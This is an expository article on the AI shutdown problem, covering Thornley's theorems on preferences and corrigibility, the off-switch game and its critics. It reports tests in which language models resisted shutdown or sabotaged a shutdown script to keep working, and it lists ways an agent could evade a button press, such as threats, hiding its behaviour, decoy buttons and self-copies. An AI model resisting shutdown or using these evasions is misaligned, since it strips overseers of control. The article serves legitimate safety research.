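# How agents with preference gaps avoid the shutdown impossibility theorems

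## The shutdown problem and the language of preferences

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues goals competently. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) posed an early version in *Corrigibility*, as part of the wider question of how to build a system that cooperates with its makers' corrections. The philosopher Elliott Thornley formulated the three-part version. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some ordinary-looking conditions of rational choice will often try to prevent or cause the button press, even when they must give up something they value to do so. One of these conditions is completeness, which rules out a certain kind of lack of preference. Thornley later proposed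 POST-agents, a family of designs that give up completeness and have no preference between lives of different lengths.

Some agents pose no shutdown problem. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. It does not know that humans can shut it down, and it has no way to stop them, so its preferences, if it has any, do not affect whether they can. The problem arises when an agent knows about its shutdown button and can interfere, for instance by disabling the button, copying itself to another server or making threats. A solution must also keep the agent useful, because if nobody can build an agent that is both safe and useful, some developer may settle for one that is useful but unsafe.

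The reason for banning an agent from causing the button to be pressed is less obvious. An agent that wants its button pressed may behave badly on purpose, which makes it less useful. Thorstad (2026) omits this ban from his version in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

The usual argument that an agent would resist shutdown is that an agent with a goal can generally do more for that goal while it is running. Avoiding shutdown is therefore a useful step towards almost any goal, even fetching coffee, and the agent needs no survival instinct to resist. Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and a step that helps one goal may be bad for the set as a whole. This is a good objection to confident forecasts that agents will resist. It does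 less to reassure someone who has to build an agent that won't resist, because they would need to know all of the agent's goals and how it weighs them.

### Evidence from current models

The best-known test is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told each model, partway through, that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models in the prompt to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

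Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, rebuilt the test at Google DeepMind and read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often included speculation that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took precedence over the maths and explained how to comply, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so even when told that a newer model would replace it, and the same prompts removed resistance in o3 and o4-mini. They conclude that unclear instructions explain the behaviour in this setting better than a survival drive does, and they warn that resistance could return in a modified setting. A commenter on their post replied that a model which sabotages a script to finish its maths is already following the logic of the general argument, regardless of who supplied the goal. That seems right, so the result does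 not solve the theoretical problem, though it does show that in this setting a sentence in the prompt could outweigh the incentive to resist shutdown.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that Thornley co-wrote, reports a newer and larger test with a narrower target. The researchers inserted stop requests into recorded coding sessions and gave seven models a tool for checking the operator's signature. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the worst single rate, 11.7%, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% throughout. Some refusals came after the model had verified the signature, and a common stated reason was that the task came first. In a smaller set of runs without the signature tool, Qwen's worst rate rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5 went from 0% to 23.0% on the same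 tasks. Those higher figures are hard to interpret, because an unsigned request might come from an attacker, and ignoring it might then be correct. The test also addresses only the first part of the shutdown problem, since, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending a request would score as fully compliant.

### Trajectories and lotteries

The theorems concern the second part, trying to prevent or cause the pressing of the button. In Thornley's framework, at each timestep the environment is in some *state* and the agent takes an *action*, which together determine the probabilities of the next state. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, or informally one possible life of the agent. The framework resembles the one that engineers use for reinforcement learning (training by reward), but it has no reward because it describes an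 agent whose training is over. Statements about what the agent believes or wants are shorthand for how it acts.

Suppose the agent cares only about making paperclips. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, writes the trajectories of such an agent as lists, with one entry for the paperclips made at each timestep and a last entry for shutdown. In

⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩

the agent makes five paperclips at timestep 1 and four at timestep 2, and shuts down at timestep 3. The *trajectory length* is the number of timesteps before shutdown, so this trajectory has length 2. The shutdown entry does not count.

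An agent rarely knows which trajectory an action will lead to, so it chooses between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over trajectories. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. A single trajectory counts as a lottery that gives that trajectory probability 1. In Thornley's example, a paperclip-maker notices that humans want to shut it down. If it resists, it gives up one paperclip at the first timestep and makes a longer life much more likely.

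| Action | Length 1 | Length 2 | Expected paperclips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.9 | ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Resist | ⟨0, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.1 | ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.9 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes its expected total of paperclips resists shutdown. This is a numerical version of the coffee argument. Resisting leaves the agent with fewer paperclips whether its life is short or long, and raises the expected total only because it makes the long life more likely.

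Allow and Resist are *same-length lotteries*, meaning that both give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths, here 1 and 2. The probabilities can differ, so despite the name, the agent can expect to live longer under one lottery than the other, as it does here. A lottery over lengths 1 and 2 and a lottery over lengths 3 and 4 are different-length lotteries, since they have no length in common. Thornley calls two lotteries part-shared-length if they share some lengths but not others.

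### Preference, indifference and preference gaps

Logicians usually start from *weak preference* ("at least as preferred as") and define the other relations from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines strict preference and indifference this way, and Thornley adds the case in which neither option is weakly preferred to the other.

| Weakly prefers X to Y? | Weakly prefers Y to X? | Relation |
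| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Strictly prefers X |
| No | Yes | Strictly prefers Y |
| Yes | Yes | Indifferent |
| No | No | Preference gap |

"Preference" without an adjective means strict preference. In the last two rows, the agent lacks a preference between X and Y, and the two cases look the same if we observe only its choices between X and Y.

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, an essay separate from the article with the three theorems, proposes telling them apart by slightly improving or worsening one of the two options and seeing whether a preference appears. If two envelopes each hold three dollar bills, you have no preference between them, but you will want whichever one gets a fourth bill. Your original lack of preference is *indifference*, because any improvement or worsening of either option produces a preference.

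A lack of preference that survives an improvement to one of the options is a *preference gap* (Thornley's term is "preferential gap"). Suppose you have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint. You prefer mint with chips to plain mint, but you still have no preference between it and pistachio. A gap need not survive every change. If the shop added raisins to the mint instead, you might prefer the pistachio.

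One might suspect a muddle here, because no assignment of a single number to each flavour can reproduce this pattern. Let *u* be a real-valued utility such that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has the higher *u*. Where the agent has no preference, neither utility can be higher, so the two must be equal. The trio then requires

*u*(pistachio) = *u*(mint)

*u*(pistachio) = *u*(mint with chips)

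*u*(mint with chips) > *u*(mint)

The first two lines imply that mint and mint with chips are equal, which contradicts the third. Thornley blames the representation, not the preferences, and an invented example with two scores per flavour supports him. Pistachio scores 3 for richness and 1 for freshness, mint scores 1 and 3, and mint with chips scores 2 and 4. The agent prefers one flavour to another only if it scores higher on both. It therefore prefers mint with chips to mint and has no preference between pistachio and either of them. These preferences are consistent, but a single scale can't represent them.

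The test agrees with the definitions in the table if weak preference is transitive. Suppose an agent is indifferent between X and Y, as the table defines indifference, and prefers Y⁺ to Y. It weakly prefers Y⁺ to Y, and Y to X, so by transitivity it weakly prefers Y⁺ to X. If it also weakly preferred X to Y⁺, it would weakly prefer Y to Y⁺, which contradicts its preference for Y⁺. So it strictly prefers Y⁺ to X, as the test requires. The same reasoning applies to the other improvements and worsenings. Going from the test back to the table also requires assuming that there are enough slightly better or worse options for the test to detect a gap.

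### Completeness

*Completeness* is the axiom that, for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. It rules out the last row of the table, so an agent with complete preferences has no preference gaps. If it lacks a preference between two options, it is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most applications of preference logic take completeness for granted, and that in many everyday cases people neither have complete preferences nor need them.

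Suppose the paperclip-maker has no preference between ⟨5, shutdown⟩ and ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩, and prefers more paperclips to fewer among trajectories of the same length. If its preferences are complete, it is indifferent between those two trajectories, so it prefers ⟨5, 5, shutdown⟩ to ⟨5, shutdown⟩. If it has a preference gap between them instead, it may also have no preference between ⟨5, 5, shutdown⟩ and ⟨5, shutdown⟩.

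### Preference as a pattern of choice

An engineer can use this only if they can tell what an agent prefers, so Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X over Y. It lacks a preference between them if and only if it would choose stochastically, sometimes taking X and sometimes Y. He does not claim that this definition captures the ordinary meaning of "preference". His aim is to create shutdownable agents, and only behaviour matters for that aim.

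Taken literally, the definition has the odd result that an agent that picks X 99 times in 100 has no preference for X. Other writers instead define a lack of preference as a disposition to stick with whatever one already has. Thornley objects that many choices have no obvious status quo. His own definition has the practical advantage that engineers can train for it directly, because they can observe and reward random choice between two options. It also makes the ice-cream example hard to dismiss. Someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chips, but reliably picks mint with chips over plain mint, has incomplete preferences in this sense, whatever they are thinking.

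### What the theorems rule out

People sometimes loosely call these results impossibility theorems, though none of them proves that a useful agent cannot also be shutdownable. Petersen uses the phrase in an exchange on the Alignment Forum, then restates the argument more carefully: useful agents that satisfy completeness and certain other properties will not be shutdownable, and those other properties are necessary for being useful, so a useful agent that is shutdownable must have incomplete preferences. Only the first premise is something a theorem could establish. The second is a claim about what competent work requires, and one could accept all the mathematics and still reject it.

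Thornley also reads the theorems conditionally, as a list of places to look for a solution. To be sure that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone, we have to be sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. For each condition, he asks whether engineers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. On a first look, he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes. He went on to investigate the completeness condition.

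## How a preference about the button becomes manipulation of it

Thornley's First Theorem does not rely on completeness. In it, he supposes that an agent has a preference about whether someone presses its shutdown button, and proves what the agent will do about it. His Second Theorem, which does assume completeness, addresses why useful agents would have such preferences.

### The shutdown-influencing state

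In a *shutdown-influencing state*, as Thornley defines it, the agent can take three actions: Leave (leave the button alone), Prevent (try to stop a press) and Cause (try to bring one about). The agent believes the button will be pressed at the next timestep with probability f if it chooses Prevent, g if it chooses Leave and h if it chooses Cause, where f < g < h. The agent shuts down immediately if the button is pressed and stays on otherwise.

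The actions differ in no other way. The agent gives up nothing by trying to influence the button, and if nobody presses it, the agent's prospects are the same whichever action it took. Real situations are rarely like this, because most of what a useful agent does affects how likely people are to switch it off. Good work gives them less reason to, and nobody wants to forbid good work. In the artificial setting, an agent that reliably chooses Prevent is *shutdown-averse*, and one that reliably chooses Cause is *shutdown-seeking*. Neither choice can be a side effect of the agent doing its job.

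### The First Theorem

The theorem has six conditions.

| Condition | In plain words |
| --- | --- |
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two lotteries stays the same whatever other options it has. |
| Transitivity | If the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z. |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one. |
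| Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | If the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, it does not care if probability moves from one to the other. |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next timestep, and judges its present actions by those predictions. |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it chose Prevent, Leave or Cause. It may still care a great deal whether a press happens. |

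An agent that meets all six conditions and prefers staying on to shutting down will reliably choose Prevent. If it prefers shutting down, it will reliably choose Cause.

To see why, let U be the lottery that the agent expects to face if nobody presses the button, and P the lottery it expects if someone does. By Backward Induction, the agent treats its actions as mixtures of the two:

Prevent = f P + (1 − f) U

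Leave = g P + (1 − g) U

Cause = h P + (1 − h) U

Strictly, a trajectory includes the agent's actions, so each action has its own version of U and P. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation makes the agent indifferent between the matching trajectories, and Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries extends this to the lotteries. By transitivity, we can swap one version for another without changing any preference. Because of Option Set Independence, we can describe these preferences without listing the other options each time.

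Suppose the agent prefers U to P. Prevent gives U its highest probability, so by Better Chances the agent prefers Prevent to both Leave and Cause. Agents reliably choose what they prefer, so this agent chooses Prevent. If it instead prefers P to U, it chooses Cause by the same reasoning.

In this example with invented numbers, an agent maximizes expected utility and assigns a utility of 10 to staying on. The table gives its expected utility when shutdown is worth 4 and, for contrast, when shutdown is worth 12.

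| Action | Probability of a press | Shutdown worth 4 | Shutdown worth 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent | 0.1 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4 | 10.2 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 | 11.8 |

The strength of the preference doesn't affect the choice, because manipulating the button has no downside for the agent in this setting. If shutdown were worth 9.99, Prevent would be better than Leave by only 0.004, and the agent would still choose it. The theorem also doesn't require the agent to maximize expected utility. The earlier theorems of Soares and colleagues covered only agents that can be represented as doing so, while Thornley's conditions cover a wider class.

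Violating most of the six conditions seems an unpromising remedy. An agent that violated Backward Induction would not think even one timestep ahead. Thornley thinks an agent must satisfy Better Chances to act even minimally sensibly under uncertainty. He thinks engineers might train useful agents to violate Transitivity or Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, but he finds it hard to see how that would keep them shutdownable. On his account, utility indifference, a design that adds a correction term to the agent's utility, violates Option Set Independence. That leaves Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, which engineers could try to make the agent violate by training it to dislike tampering.

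### The Third Theorem: paying to influence the button

In practice, tampering with the button takes time, energy and computing power, so perhaps an agent with work to do will leave it alone because tampering isn't worth the trouble. Thornley's Third Theorem is why he doesn't rely on this.

He uses a number, the agent's utility, to represent how far the agent achieves its goals at each timestep, so a list such as ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ now records utilities. The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Completeness and a new condition, *Pareto Indifference*, under which the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same utility at every timestep and the button is pressed at the same time in both or in neither.

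The theorem also needs the agent to be patient. Let **a**, **b** and **c** be sequences of utilities, any of which may be empty. Let i be the utility at some earlier timestep and j the utility at a later one, and let e be a positive amount. With two multipliers, k and l, the theorem compares four lives, named here for convenience:

| Life | Utilities |
| --- | --- |
| Long | ⟨**a**, i, **b**, j, **c**⟩ |
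| Short | ⟨**a**, i, **b**, shutdown⟩ |
| Wait | ⟨**a**, i − e, **b**, j + ke, **c**⟩ |
| Rush | ⟨**a**, i + e, **b**, j − le, **c**⟩ |

*Patience* holds for these values if the agent prefers Wait to Long, and Long to Rush.

In other words, the agent will give up e earlier to gain ke later, and it will turn down an extra e earlier if that means losing le later. For every set of values that satisfies Patience, the agent then has at least one of these preferences:

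- it prefers Wait to Short, or
- it prefers Short to Rush.

An agent with the upper preference will accept e less at the earlier timestep to avoid shutdown, while an agent with the lower preference will forgo an extra e to be shut down.

The proof compares the unaltered long life, ⟨**a**, i, **b**, j, **c**⟩, with the short life that ends in shutdown after **b**. Completeness leaves three cases. If the agent prefers the long life to the short one, it also prefers the version with e less earlier and ke more later, because it likes that version even better than the unaltered long life. It will therefore give up e earlier to avoid shutdown. If it prefers the short life, the same reasoning in reverse shows that it will make a sacrifice to cause shutdown. If it is indifferent, both results follow.

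Thornley gives the example of an agent whose utility at each timestep is the number of facts it discovers. He suggests that to be even minimally useful, the agent should prefer finding 101 facts at timestep 2 to finding 50 at timestep 1. Suppose also that an extra timestep with no discoveries makes no difference to it. To this agent, ⟨50, shutdown⟩ is then exactly as good as ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. Because it is patient, it would rather have ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ than ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩, so by Transitivity it also prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It will give up 50 facts, and the resources it would have used to find them, to stay on for one more timestep.

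In an extension of the case that is not in Thornley's paper, the agent multiplies the value of a fact by a discount factor for each timestep it has to wait. The higher this factor, the more patient the agent is, and the more facts it would give up at timestep 1 to avoid a shutdown and find 101 facts afterwards.

| Discount factor per timestep | Most facts given up, if the 101 come one timestep later | Most facts given up, if they come ten timesteps later |
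| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 35 |
| 1 (perfectly patient) | 100 | 100 |

Shutdown removes everything that would have come after it, so an agent that gives more weight to later timesteps has more to lose or gain from a button press, and has reason to act further in advance. In the theorem's terms, a more patient agent needs a smaller multiplier k, so it will accept a larger sacrifice e for the same later gain ke.

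This suggests a remedy that denies Patience by training agents with rewards that shrink over time. Thornley finds it promising, but the table shows that an agent that would give up at most 10 facts to avoid shutdown would also refuse to put 11 facts' worth of effort into an experiment that yields 101 facts at the next timestep. The remedy works only if people can ensure that tampering requires a larger sacrifice than the agent will accept, and making the agent more useful by making it more patient increases the sacrifice it will accept. Still, the theorem concerns preferences between whole lives, and doesn't establish that an agent will ever have a workable way to get the longer one.

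### Training an aversion to tampering

Training an agent to be averse to manipulating the button means rejecting the condition Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Engineers put the agent where it can block someone's access to the button, reward it less when it blocks access and more when it doesn't, and continue training until it reliably lets the person press the button. Thornley has two worries about the result.

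An agent's aversion to manipulating the button may be too narrow, because the agent can prevent or get around a press without blocking the button itself. It could hide behaviour that people would object to, argue misleadingly against a press, make promises or threats, get other agents to do the blocking, set up a decoy button, or create versions of itself that ignore the button. Engineers could train against each of these methods, but the agent might still avoid only those, because there seems to be no simple rule for what counts as manipulation. A patient agent would then spend resources to find a method they had missed.

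Thornley also worries that the aversion may be too weak. In the example with 10 for staying on and 4 for shutdown, Prevent beats Leave by 2.4, so an agent with an aversion worth 3 chooses Leave. If the agent later finds an opportunity that makes staying on worth 1,000, the advantage of Prevent rises to 398.4 and the aversion is too weak to stop it. He thinks nobody can currently measure an AI system's aversions well enough to rule this out. An aversion that the agent can trade off against its other goals is just another drawback of tampering, and the Third Theorem gives a reason to expect patient agents to tamper despite drawbacks.

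The worry about narrowness is easier to challenge than the worry about strength. In criticizing another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, Thorstad argues that current models learn general features of situations and apply them to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either. This makes models less likely to learn a list of unconnected aversions than it may once have seemed. The argument is less reassuring about the strength of those aversions, since a model can recognize manipulation and still judge it worthwhile.

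### The off-switch game

Another remedy changes what the agent learns from a button press rather than its attitude to tampering. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to maximize a human's utility but does not know what that utility is. The robot is considering an action and moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows the action's utility to her, and if she is rational, she allows it exactly when that utility is at least 0.

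In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example of Stuart Russell's. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60, so booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice says yes with probability 0.6, and her average gain in that case is 30. If she says no, she gets 0. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking at once, because Alice's veto avoids a 0.4 chance of losing 20 on average.

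Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is rational, deferring to her is never worse than the robot's other options. Deferring is strictly better if the robot assigns positive probability both to the action being good for her and to its being bad.

This can happen even when all six of the First Theorem's conditions hold, because Rob's situation is outside the theorem's setting. In a shutdown-influencing state, the agent's prospects if it stays on are the same whichever action it took. Rob's prospects depend on his action, since a booking that nobody stops is worth 30 on average if Alice has approved it and 10 if Rob never asked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues confirm that this link matters by showing that the robot never gains by waiting if the human presses the switch at random.

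The result depends on the human choosing well. Their example of a human who doesn't is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, whom it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch. For a robot whose belief about the action's utility follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive its incentive to defer as

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its utility rises, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's good sense, and shrinks if she is likely to interfere needlessly. Designers cannot just add uncertainty to strengthen it, because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants does less good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that a press of the switch is the robot's only source of information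 in their model. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needed elsewhere, and then decide whether to act.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad uses this work to argue that the First Theorem describes the wrong situation, because it concerns what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to shut down. The worrying case, he argues, is an agent that ignores a request. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when asked.

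Thorstad's *Enriched Shutdown-Influencing State* therefore adds a step in which a human may ask the agent to shut down. The agent updates its beliefs, and only then chooses whether to tamper with the button. Thorstad expects the request to affect the agent's preferences in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on could end very badly, which may make the agent prefer shutdown. And because the agent has now been asked to shut down, an agent that cares about respecting human preferences will not be indifferent between obeying and resisting. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation without special training against tampering.

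In the earlier example, the agent might need little evidence to prefer shutdown. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it values a catastrophe at −100 and that, because of the request, it believes staying on will lead to one with probability r. Staying on is then worth 10 − 110r, which is less than the 4 for shutdown when r exceeds about 5.5%.

The theorem still holds after a shutdown request, because the request is an earlier part of the trajectory and the agent's beliefs when it chooses already include what it learned from that request. If the agent now prefers shutdown, the theorem implies that it will reliably choose Cause, and Thorstad calls many such agents shutdown-seeking. In Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, that still counts as a failure, though a mild one when a human has just asked for the shutdown. The dispute is over whether the agent would still prefer to stay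 on after a request.

The effect of a request depends on what the agent values. The figure of −100 assumes that the agent cares about catastrophes for people. For an agent that cares only about paperclips, a request is mainly evidence that a press is coming. If the request raises the probability of a press under Leave from 0.5 to 0.8, the advantage of Prevent over Leave grows from 2.4 to 4.2, so the agent has more reason to resist than it had before the request.

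Thornley doubts that engineers can reliably give agents the right values. Human preferences are complex, no simple formula captures them, and engineers who train systems by automated trial and error have little idea what goes on inside them. He cites chatbots that threatened one user and urged another to leave his wife. Thorstad replies that the argument for catastrophe needs far more than imperfect alignment. It needs an agent so unconcerned with people that it would cause a disaster even after an emphatic warning. He compares imperfect alignment to that of his dog, which often disobeys him but will not eat him. Thorstad is right that the theorem does not establish this lack of concern, and anyone who uses the theorem to predict catastrophe has to argue for it separately. But Thornley wants agents that remain shutdownable if alignment turns out badly, and the enriched state offers no protection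 in that case.

### Neth's criticism

Neth grants much more than Thornley does by considering an AI that wants only what is best for the human. He argues that even this AI may refuse to defer, for two reasons.

First, the agent may not value learning. The off-switch result resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. Good's proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to worst cases, or that use imprecise probabilities, sometimes do better by their own standards if they avoid information, and designers might want agents of either kind. Certainty about updating is also hard to justify, since exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can malfunction. An agent with even a small doubt about its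 own updating will face some situation in which maximizing expected utility means rejecting free information. This part of the argument removes the guarantee that an agent will defer to humans, but it doesn't show how often such situations would involve an off switch.

Neth's second reason is that the AI may not learn what the human actually prefers. Rob might hear Alice over a noisy line and mistake a yes for a no. If Rob mishears her with probability ε, in either direction, asking in the original example is worth 18 − 26ε. That is still better than booking at once unless Rob mishears more than about 31% of answers. The margin is smaller if Rob is more confident and thinks Alice's utility lies anywhere between −10 and 90. Neth calculates that, with perfect hearing, asking is then worth 40.5 and booking at once is worth 40. With errors, the same arithmetic makes asking worth 40.5 − 41ε, so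 Rob stops asking once the error rate passes about 1.2%.

A better-informed human does not always help either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant, and includes an example in which giving her strictly more information makes the AI defer to her less often, even though both follow the best joint policy. In all these versions of the game, the AI defers because it expects the human's decision to improve the outcome. If it is nearly sure of its plan, a slight doubt about her answer is enough for it to go ahead without asking her.

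## What the completeness axiom does in the proofs

The First Theorem applies only to agents that have a preference about whether someone presses the button, so one remedy would be an agent without such a preference. But an agent with complete preferences can lack this preference only by being indifferent, and any improvement to either staying on or shutting down ends the indifference.

### The two-utility result

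Soares and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tried to combine two utility functions in one agent. In their model, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. If they haven't pressed it, the agent's payoff comes from a utility function for ordinary work. If they have, the agent gets a payoff of c for shutting down and less for anything else, so it shuts down whenever it observes a press.

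On its own, the shutdown function would produce the same behaviour whether c were 5 or 5,000, as long as every other action scored lower. In the joined function, c also sets how much ordinary work being shut down is worth. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will sacrifice some value to make a button press less likely if c is too low, and more likely if c is too high.

Let v be the agent's payoff if it leaves the button alone and nobody presses it, and let p be the probability of a press if it leaves the button alone. Suppose a manipulative action lowers this probability to q and costs the agent χ units of ordinary work, which affect its payoff only if nobody presses the button. The agent prefers to manipulate when

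(1 − q)(v − χ) + qc > (1 − p)v + pc,

which rearranges to

c < v − χ(1 − q)/(p − q).

By the same arithmetic, the agent will give up χ to raise the probability of a press from p to r when c > v + χ(1 − r)/(r − p). The table gives these limits for v = 10 and the press probabilities from the earlier invented example (0.1 for Prevent, 0.5 for Leave and 0.9 for Cause).

| Cost of manipulation | Agent prevents a press if c is below | Agent causes a press if c is above |
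| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.75 | 10.25 |
| 0.1 | 9.775 | 10.025 |
| 0.01 | 9.9775 | 10.0025 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the agent loses nothing by manipulating the shutdown button, it leaves the button alone only when it values shutting down and staying on exactly equally. If it would lose something, a range of payoffs is safe, and Soares and colleagues note that valuing the two almost equally may then be enough. The range narrows as that loss shrinks, which is a problem for a designer whose agent keeps getting more capable.

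In this simple model, a designer can strike the balance by setting c to the most utility available if nobody presses the button, but keeping the balance is harder. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out balanced and then wins the lottery. If v rises from 10 to 1,000 and manipulation lowers utility by 1, the safe range for c becomes 997.75 to 1,000.25, and an agent with c still at 10 will accept that loss to prevent a press. An agent whose prospects collapse has an incentive to cause a press instead.

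The proofs don't distinguish manipulation from other actions that change the chance of a press. An agent that spends extra effort making its subagents obey shutdown commands may reassure the programmers and so make a press less likely, and this action has the same formal pattern as bribing them. The proofs also use nothing specific to shutdown. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* presents the results as straightforward consequences of maximizing expected utility, which seems right. Expected utility gives every lottery a single number, so the agent can always compare a life that ends in a press with one that doesn't. The completeness axiom requires the agent to be able to make every such comparison, even if it doesn't assign numbers to lotteries.

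### The Second Theorem

Thornley needs only three conditions for the Second Theorem: Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Suppose an agent meets all three and lacks a preference between lotteries X and Y. Then:

- it prefers to Y every lottery that it prefers to X, and prefers to X every lottery that it prefers to Y
- if it prefers X to some lottery, it also prefers Y to that lottery, and the same holds with X and Y exchanged.

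Suppose an agent makes paperclips. Let S(5) be a short trajectory in which it makes 5 kg of them, and L(5) a long trajectory in which it also makes 5 kg. The agent has no preference between S(5) and L(5), but among long trajectories it prefers those with more paperclips.

1. The agent lacks a preference between S(5) and L(5). By Completeness, this is indifference, so it weakly prefers each to the other.
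2. It prefers L(5.1) to L(5).
3. It therefore weakly prefers L(5.1) to L(5), and L(5) to S(5). By Transitivity, it weakly prefers L(5.1) to S(5).
4. Transitivity also rules out a weak preference the other way, as in the earlier argument about indifference, so it strictly prefers L(5.1) to S(5).

The agent had no preference about trajectory length, but it now prefers the long trajectory because it makes an extra 100 grams there. If it had made 5.1 kg in the short trajectory instead, the same steps would show that it prefers the short one.

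The proof uses completeness in step 1. Without it, the agent might weakly prefer neither S(5) nor L(5) to the other, and the chain in step 3 would lack its second link. The proof also needs Option Set Independence, though less visibly, to combine preferences from three different choices.

Thornley gives a shorter version in *Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, with one short trajectory and two long ones. If the agent prefers one long trajectory to the other and its preferences are complete, it can lack a preference between the short trajectory and at most one of the long ones. This version has no separate Transitivity condition because Thornley's definition of indifference already includes the instances the proof needs. The shorter version is easier to follow, but readers may overlook this assumption, which some might want to reject. Its advantage is that it only requires a useful agent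 to have at least one preference between two trajectories of the same length.

### The dilemma for useful agents

A useful agent will have many such preferences. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long trajectory, and prefers more facts to fewer within each length. This gives 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. The agent can be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long trajectory. If there were two, it would also be indifferent between those two, but it prefers the one with more facts. The agent is therefore indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs and has a preference in at least 30.

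A less discriminating agent can have more ties. To extend Thornley's example, suppose the agent sorts the six trajectories of each length into tiers of equal size and is indifferent within each tier.

| Tiers within each length | Most pairs without a preference | Fewest pairs with one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 6 | 30 |
| 3 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 36 | 0 |

Only the agent in the last row can be indifferent to length in every pair, but it is also indifferent between discovering five facts and discovering none. It would choose between them at random, so it would be useless. The agent in the first row can do the job, but it has a preference about length in most pairs, and under the conditions of the First Theorem it will act on such a preference by trying to influence whether the button is pressed.

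An agent that prefers shorter trajectories won't resist having its shutdown button pressed, but it may try to get the button pressed instead of doing its work. Some preferences about length may also be worth keeping. Thorstad argues that a longer life is often worth preferring because an agent can use the extra time to keep doing good. If so, some of the preferences that the theorem predicts are part of doing good work, and an agent without them would do that work less well.

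Thornley claims only that discriminating agents will "often" try to influence the button. He calls his example unduly precise and says that a useful agent needs only to have many preferences between trajectories of the same length, and generally to favour those with more facts. Whether "often" becomes "nearly always" depends on which pairs the agent faces. The 30 out of 36 is a count of possible comparisons, and an agent could in principle face only the other 6.

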